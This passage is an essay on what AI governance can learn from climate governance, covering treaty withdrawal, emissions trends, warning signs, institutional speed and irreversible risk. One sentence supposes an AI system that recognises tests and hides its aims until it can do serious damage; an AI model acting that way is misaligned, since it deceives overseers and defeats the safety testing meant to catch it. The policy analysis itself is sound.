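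Experts disagree about the effect of US withdrawal on the negotiations. Joanna Depledge of Cambridge University told Carbon Brief that the loss of one of the convention's 196 members would not make cooperation collapse, though it might have done ten years earlier. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, thought the talks might go better without an obstructive American delegation. Sue Biniaz, a former US negotiator who helped to design the Paris Agreement, feared they would go worse, because the United States had often brokered compromises.

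The November 2026 conference in Turkey gives some support to Biniaz's view, because the absence of one reluctant government did not produce agreement among the rest. The United States sent no official delegation for the second year running, and the talks became the longest of any COP. The hosts proposed a final "pact", but the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) notes that governments still adopted many smaller decisions, and that around 80 countries signed a separate pledge on electricity. One conference is too little evidence to tell what the Americans would have changed, and earlier conferences often went badly when they attended.

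A country can also obstruct a treaty from outside. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against governments and negotiators that backed the International Maritime Organization's plan to cut emissions from shipping. The organization postponed the plan.

The climate regime has survived partly because it requires so little of its members. Cuts by other countries still help if the United States doesn't take part, since it produces only about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide. An AI treaty would be much weaker without the United States. Most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is American, so the treaty would not cover most of what it was supposed to govern. The remaining members might also decide that restraint was pointless if American companies faced no limits.

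Stronger domestic approval at the start may not prevent this. American presidents joined Paris without the Senate, and the country has since left, rejoined and left again. But the Senate had unanimously approved the climate convention, and the president still gave notice of withdrawal without consulting it. The law is unsettled, though the usual view among American lawyers is that a president can withdraw from a treaty without anyone else's approval. Lawyers also disagree about whether a future president would need a new Senate vote to return. Other governments have heard American promises to return before, and visiting Democrats made another at the conference in Turkey, saying that the country would rejoin Paris "with humility", according to Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*.

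Treaty designers can do more about the incentives to stay. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would have lost customers for its chemicals, and a developing country would also have lost payments. An AI treaty could give only members access to chips or to one another's markets. That might keep most countries in, but it would be much harder to use against the United States, because American companies design most of the best chips and own many of the largest data centres. For the United States to stay, its government would have to see the treaty as protection against a danger it feared, particularly from China.

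A year's notice of withdrawal is reasonable for a climate treaty, because one country's emissions over twelve months make little difference to global temperature, but an AI company could train several generations of models in that time. An AI treaty would need inspections that continued until the withdrawal took effect, and an agreement on what other members could do if a country gave notice and then started a forbidden training run.

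## How well climate governance has worked and how other risks differ

In 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, the world emitted the equivalent of 32.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, excluding forestry and other land use. In 2025 it emitted 54.1 billion tonnes, 68% more, according to the European Commission's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026). Anyone who wants to copy the climate institutions has to explain why they are worth copying despite this rise in emissions.

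### Emissions and expected warming

The best defence of the system is that emissions would have grown faster without it. They rose by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 but by only 0.8% a year since, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the UN Environment Programme's latest annual assessment. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 9% higher. Emissions are still rising, however. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut theirs by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

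Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will probably fall by about 0.4% in 2026. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes this largely to the conflict with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which cut oil use, so climate policy explains little of the decline.

The outlook for 2100 has improved more than emissions have. The table compares what researchers expected around the time of the Paris Agreement with what they expect now.

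| Assumption | Expected warming by 2100, around 2015 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Governments continue their current policies | a little under 4°C | 2.7–2.8°C |
| Governments also meet their targets for the next decade or so | 3–3.5°C | 2.6°C |

The older figures come from Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming*, which reports a drop of about 1°C under current policies, and PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). UNEP now expects 2.8°C of warming under current policies. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7°C, or 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets.

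According to PBL, the Dutch environmental agency, 0.1°C of the drop in projected warming between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports came from new methods rather than actual progress. Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies has barely moved since 2021, because new measures in some countries have cancelled out retreats in others.

Climate governance has failed by its own standard. UNEP considers it too late to keep warming close to 1.5°C, and the lowest peak still achievable is 1.7–1.8°C. Staying within that peak would require a 45% cut in emissions by 2035, but the latest pledges add up to a cut of 11–15%. Still, the world has avoided about a degree of the warming people feared in 2015, which is a large achievement if climate institutions were responsible.

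### Institutions or cheap solar power?

UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a "pivotal" role in the lower projections and in the growth of renewable energy (Tandon and Keating 2025, *UNEP*). Comparisons between countries are better evidence, because UNEP helped found the IPCC and has its own reasons to view the system favorably.

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) studied 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 and found that each new climate law reduced carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by about 0.8% in its first three years and 1.8% after that. The laws they counted included ordinary energy measures as well as framework laws. Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test, looking for sudden drops in emissions after 1,500 policies in 41 countries. They found only 63 large drops, mostly where governments had combined several measures. Their method would miss policies that worked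 gradually, so the number that worked is probably higher.

The evidence on treaties is weaker. Maamoun (2019) estimated that the Kyoto Protocol had left members' emissions about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been, but Almer and Winkler (2017) used a similar method and found hardly any effect.

The rival explanation is that clean technology became cheap. Growth in solar power, wind power and electric cars now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, according to the Global Carbon Project, and half of the avoided emissions are in China. China had no emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol and first built up its solar industry largely to sell panels abroad. Solar and wind have also grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, so governments cannot have planned all of this growth when they adopted the Paris Agreement.

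Solar panels became cheap partly because governments paid for them when they were expensive. Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) traced the fall in panel prices since 1980 and found that policies like Germany's helped a great deal by giving companies a reason to fund research and build larger factories. It therefore makes little sense to treat policy and technology as competing explanations.

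A better question is whether those policies needed the institutions that people now want to copy. Germany passed its solar law nineteen years before its national framework law, though it had already accepted a target under Kyoto. Researchers can isolate the effect of a single policy, as they have for the EU's carbon market, but this is harder for the IPCC and the Paris Agreement because there is only one of each. The studies of national laws give good reason to believe that climate policy has slowed emissions, but researchers can only guess how much of that policy governments would have adopted without the IPCC and the treaties.

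Climate policy had substitutes for fossil fuels to promote. *Existential Change* (Beard and Kemp, 2024) argues that the world already has the technologies it needs to stop causing climate change but lacks the institutions to spread them fairly and fast enough. AI policy has no comparable substitute to promote, because nobody yet has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI systems. The nearest equivalent to Germany's solar law would be for a government to pay generously for safety research until safe systems cost no more than unsafe ones.

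### Harm that gives warning

Climate damage mostly grows gradually. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the present level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. A minister who delays for five years can therefore know roughly how much warming the delay will add, and the next minister can still prevent further warming. Climate Action Tracker already lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe last summer among the recent effects of warming, which is still less than half of what current policies would bring by 2100.

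Beard and Kemp warn against judging the danger of climate change by temperature alone. They think 3°C of warming could be manageable in a world of cooperation, trust and good technology, but catastrophic in one with high inequality, armed conflict and mass-produced autonomous weapons. Some parts of the climate, such as ice sheets and ocean currents, could also pass points from which they would not recover. Even so, the temperature rises slowly enough for governments to anticipate it.

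A pandemic gives weeks of warning, and the early cases may look like ordinary pneumonia. AI may or may not give warning before a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the most useful kind of warning because it revealed a serious problem without causing a catastrophe. An essay in Resources, the magazine of the American think tank Resources for the Future, treats the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as another warning. But a system that could recognise a test and hide its aims might behave well until it was able to do serious damage, in which case the absence of incidents would be misleading.

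More warning does not guarantee more action on climate, since governments have had clear warnings since 1990 and emissions have risen in nearly every year since. Hale's early action paradox helps to explain why. A frightening AI incident might prompt a faster response than thirty years of rising temperatures have, as the thalidomide disaster did for medicines. But relying on this would be a gamble, because the first serious incident might be too large to survive.

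### The time institutions take

The first national framework law on climate change, the British Act of 2008, came eighteen years after the IPCC's first report in 1990. The Act took about three and a half years from campaigners' first draft to royal assent, which is quick for a law of its kind.

The UN's AI panel cites two rates of growth in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. At the slower rate, a doubling every seven months, the tasks would become 64 times as long in the time a similar law took to pass. At the faster rate, they would become over a thousand times as long. AI also advanced while the EU was passing its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which became law in 2024. Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models, partly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT after the proposal.

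Still, governments have moved faster on AI than they did on the climate. The EU had a binding AI law before the UN's AI panel existed, whereas climate legislation came long after the science. Legislators do not have to repeat the climate sequence of panel, treaty and national law, and for AI they probably should not. AI's rapid change also means that governments can get feedback on their policies sooner. Britain will not receive the final account of its seventh carbon budget until 2044, but a government that required safety tests for new models could learn within a year whether the tests had found any problems.

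How soon a catastrophe might happen also affects the politics. Resources contrasts climate change, whose greatest dangers lie decades or centuries ahead, with AI catastrophes that some experts expect within several years. If those experts are right, today's voters and ministers would be among the victims, and by protecting themselves they would also protect future generations. But many people doubt that the danger is so close, and a politician who shares their doubts has no stronger reason to act than if the danger were expected in 2100.

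### Billions of emitters and a few developers

Almost everyone on Earth causes some emissions by cooking, travelling or buying manufactured goods, but only a few companies, mostly American or Chinese, can train the most capable AI models. This is the difference that most clearly makes AI easier to govern, since inspectors could visit every major developer in a few weeks.

Fossil fuel production is also concentrated, which makes the contrast a little less sharp. The Carbon Majors database links 57 producers of coal, oil, gas and cement to 80% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions between 2016 and 2022. Governments could have limited these producers' output directly, but they mostly regulated the burning of fuel. They did so partly because the producers were powerful and often state-owned, and partly because limiting production would have raised prices for everyone who depended on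 the fuel. Large AI companies are also powerful, and dependence on their products is growing.

Slowing AI development would require less sacrifice from ordinary people than climate policy does, at least for now. To meet its carbon budgets, Britain needs millions of households to change how they travel and heat their homes. If the next generation of AI models were delayed, everyone could keep using the current ones. People would lose the benefits of better models, perhaps including new medicines, but it is easier to persuade voters to wait for something new than to give up something they already have.

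A country also has a stronger interest of its own in caution here than in cutting emissions. If Britain cuts its emissions, most of the benefit goes to other countries. If a country prevents one of its companies from losing control of a dangerous system, it protects its own people, who would suffer along with everyone else. A large country therefore has a good reason to regulate its developers even if no one else does. But this reason disappears if its leaders believe a rival would build the same system anyway, and less carefully.

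These advantages may not last, because better algorithms will let more groups train dangerous models. Pandemics already have more possible sources, since thousands of laboratories work with pathogens and a new pathogen can emerge from any farm or market where people and animals mix.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Climate institutions have improved largely by trial and error. The EU issued too many emissions permits and later withdrew some. Britain missed a voluntary target and then passed a law. Governments are now planning in a similar way for what to do after missing the 1.5°C limit. On UNEP's lowest remaining path, the world would overshoot the limit and then remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century to bring temperatures back down.

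That plan shows that correcting a policy is much easier than undoing its effects. The amount equals more than seven years of current emissions, and the Global Carbon Project calculates that newer removal methods, which exclude tree planting, each year offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions. Lower temperatures would not bring back extinct species or quickly rebuild an ice sheet, but people would still be there to try again, using what they had learned.

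An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it or no way to recover. If a badly governed technology carried a 0.5% chance of such a catastrophe each year, twenty years of trial and error would carry a 9.5% risk (1 − 0.995^20) before improved rules took effect. Trial and error has worked tolerably for carbon markets, but it would be reckless at that level of risk.

Most failures of AI governance, such as a leaked model or a failed safety test, would fall far short of a catastrophe, so regulators can learn from them if developers have to report them. Aviation regulators learn this way from near misses as well as crashes. The approach works only if small failures resemble a catastrophic one closely enough for people to learn from them how to prevent it, and nobody can be sure that they do for advanced AI.

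Irreversibility is the strongest argument for drastic precautions, but Beard and Kemp point out that a response can be worse than the danger. In their climate example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might lower the risk in an average future, but if a nuclear war stopped the spraying, the warming it had suppressed would return very quickly. They also fear that leaders will use global threats to justify emergency powers or mass surveillance. An AI agreement that gave two governments permanent control over the world's computing power could also be hard to reverse. Beard and Kemp suggest choosing between such risks through public deliberation and decision rules that compare the worst outcome of each option. These rules give little guidance when both acting and waiting could end in catastrophe.

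### Using the parallels

Beard and Kemp's main advice to people who study existential risk is to ask better questions. They would ask how much climate change adds to the overall risk of extinction or collapse in a particular kind of world, rather than whether it is an existential risk. They think a yes-or-no answer is wrong for something that varies in likelihood, and that the yes-or-no question ignores how warming combines with other threats. On this view, Ord's separate estimates for climate change, nuclear war and AI leave out much of the danger, which comes from one disaster making another more likely. The objection is fair, though governments still need some way to rank problems when deciding where to spend money.

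Like Hughes and colleagues, they think the IPCC's consensus rule encourages caution about extreme risks, and they want designers of new panels to account for this. They add that some climate researchers have avoided the worst cases for fear of making people fatalistic. Beard and Kemp reply that studies of frightening messages have had mixed results, and that one of the most cited found worry more effective than hope at building support for climate policy.

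The Resources essay offers more practical lessons and describes AI as climate change "on steroids".

| Lesson from climate and energy policy | What the essay recommends for AI |
|---|---|
| A small chance of catastrophe can justify strong action. | Congress should set rules for powerful models and not leave decisions about their release to executives. |
| People accept large projects more readily if they have a say and a share of the benefits. | Companies should consult communities about data centres, hire locally and avoid large tax breaks. |
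| Places such as Alaska and Norway save part of their oil revenue in permanent funds. | The government could tax AI and invest some of the money for the public. |
| Towns that depend on coal, oil or gas suffer if nobody plans for its decline. | The government should prepare wage insurance, health coverage and training for people who lose their jobs. |

Only the first lesson deals directly with catastrophic risk. It relies on a 2014 paper by Martin Weitzman, who argued that very unlikely outcomes can dominate the expected cost of warming if the damage grows faster than the probability shrinks. A 1% chance of losing $100 trillion has an expected cost of $1 trillion, but a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000 trillion has an expected cost of $10 trillion. This is a good reason not to ignore AI risk merely because it seems unlikely. But it doesn't determine how much to spend, which can change a hundredfold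 depending on the probability one chooses.

The essay ends with a caution that better research on AI policy could go unused. American researchers worked out many sensible climate policies, including a carbon price, that Congress never adopted.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on what AI safety can learn from the climate movement, advises campaigners not to set their strategies against one another. It also acknowledges that many climate campaigners were wrong to see China as an obstacle after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. The essay uses this to question similar assumptions about China and AI. A country's position can change, but China's record on solar power is only weak evidence of what it would do about AI. China makes money from solar panels,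 and cutting its own emissions fits well with selling them, whereas slowing down AI would mean giving up profits and perhaps military power.

Josephine Schwab, who works on AI governance, has argued in an essay that AI researchers are neglecting decades of climate experience with uncertainty, delay and international coordination. A reader who works on climate change accepted many of the parallels but found few usable steps in them, and thought they mainly showed how hard it is to act wisely on such problems. Schwab agreed that the essay was more of a diagnosis and proposed three measures: legally binding capability thresholds that a model must not cross without further checks, treaties that leave members worse off if they withdraw, and campaigns that work through existing political channels.

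The objection to using climate institutions as models is strong. Schwab's thresholds draw on the Montreal Protocol, where scientists could give governments something specific to measure, but Schwab concedes that fast progress makes such limits difficult to set for AI. The case for making agreements harder to leave assumes that the Paris Agreement failed partly because countries could leave freely. But hardly any have left, and weak pledges from those that stayed have done more damage. Lessons about what to avoid can still be useful, as Hatz argues about nuclear history.

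Schwab's third proposal is the easiest to act on, since climate groups have spent decades building relationships with legislators. In Britain, however, climate policy now divides the parties, and AI campaigners who rely too heavily on its supporters could lose Conservative support before Parliament has debated a law. The proposal would not have carried this risk in 2008.
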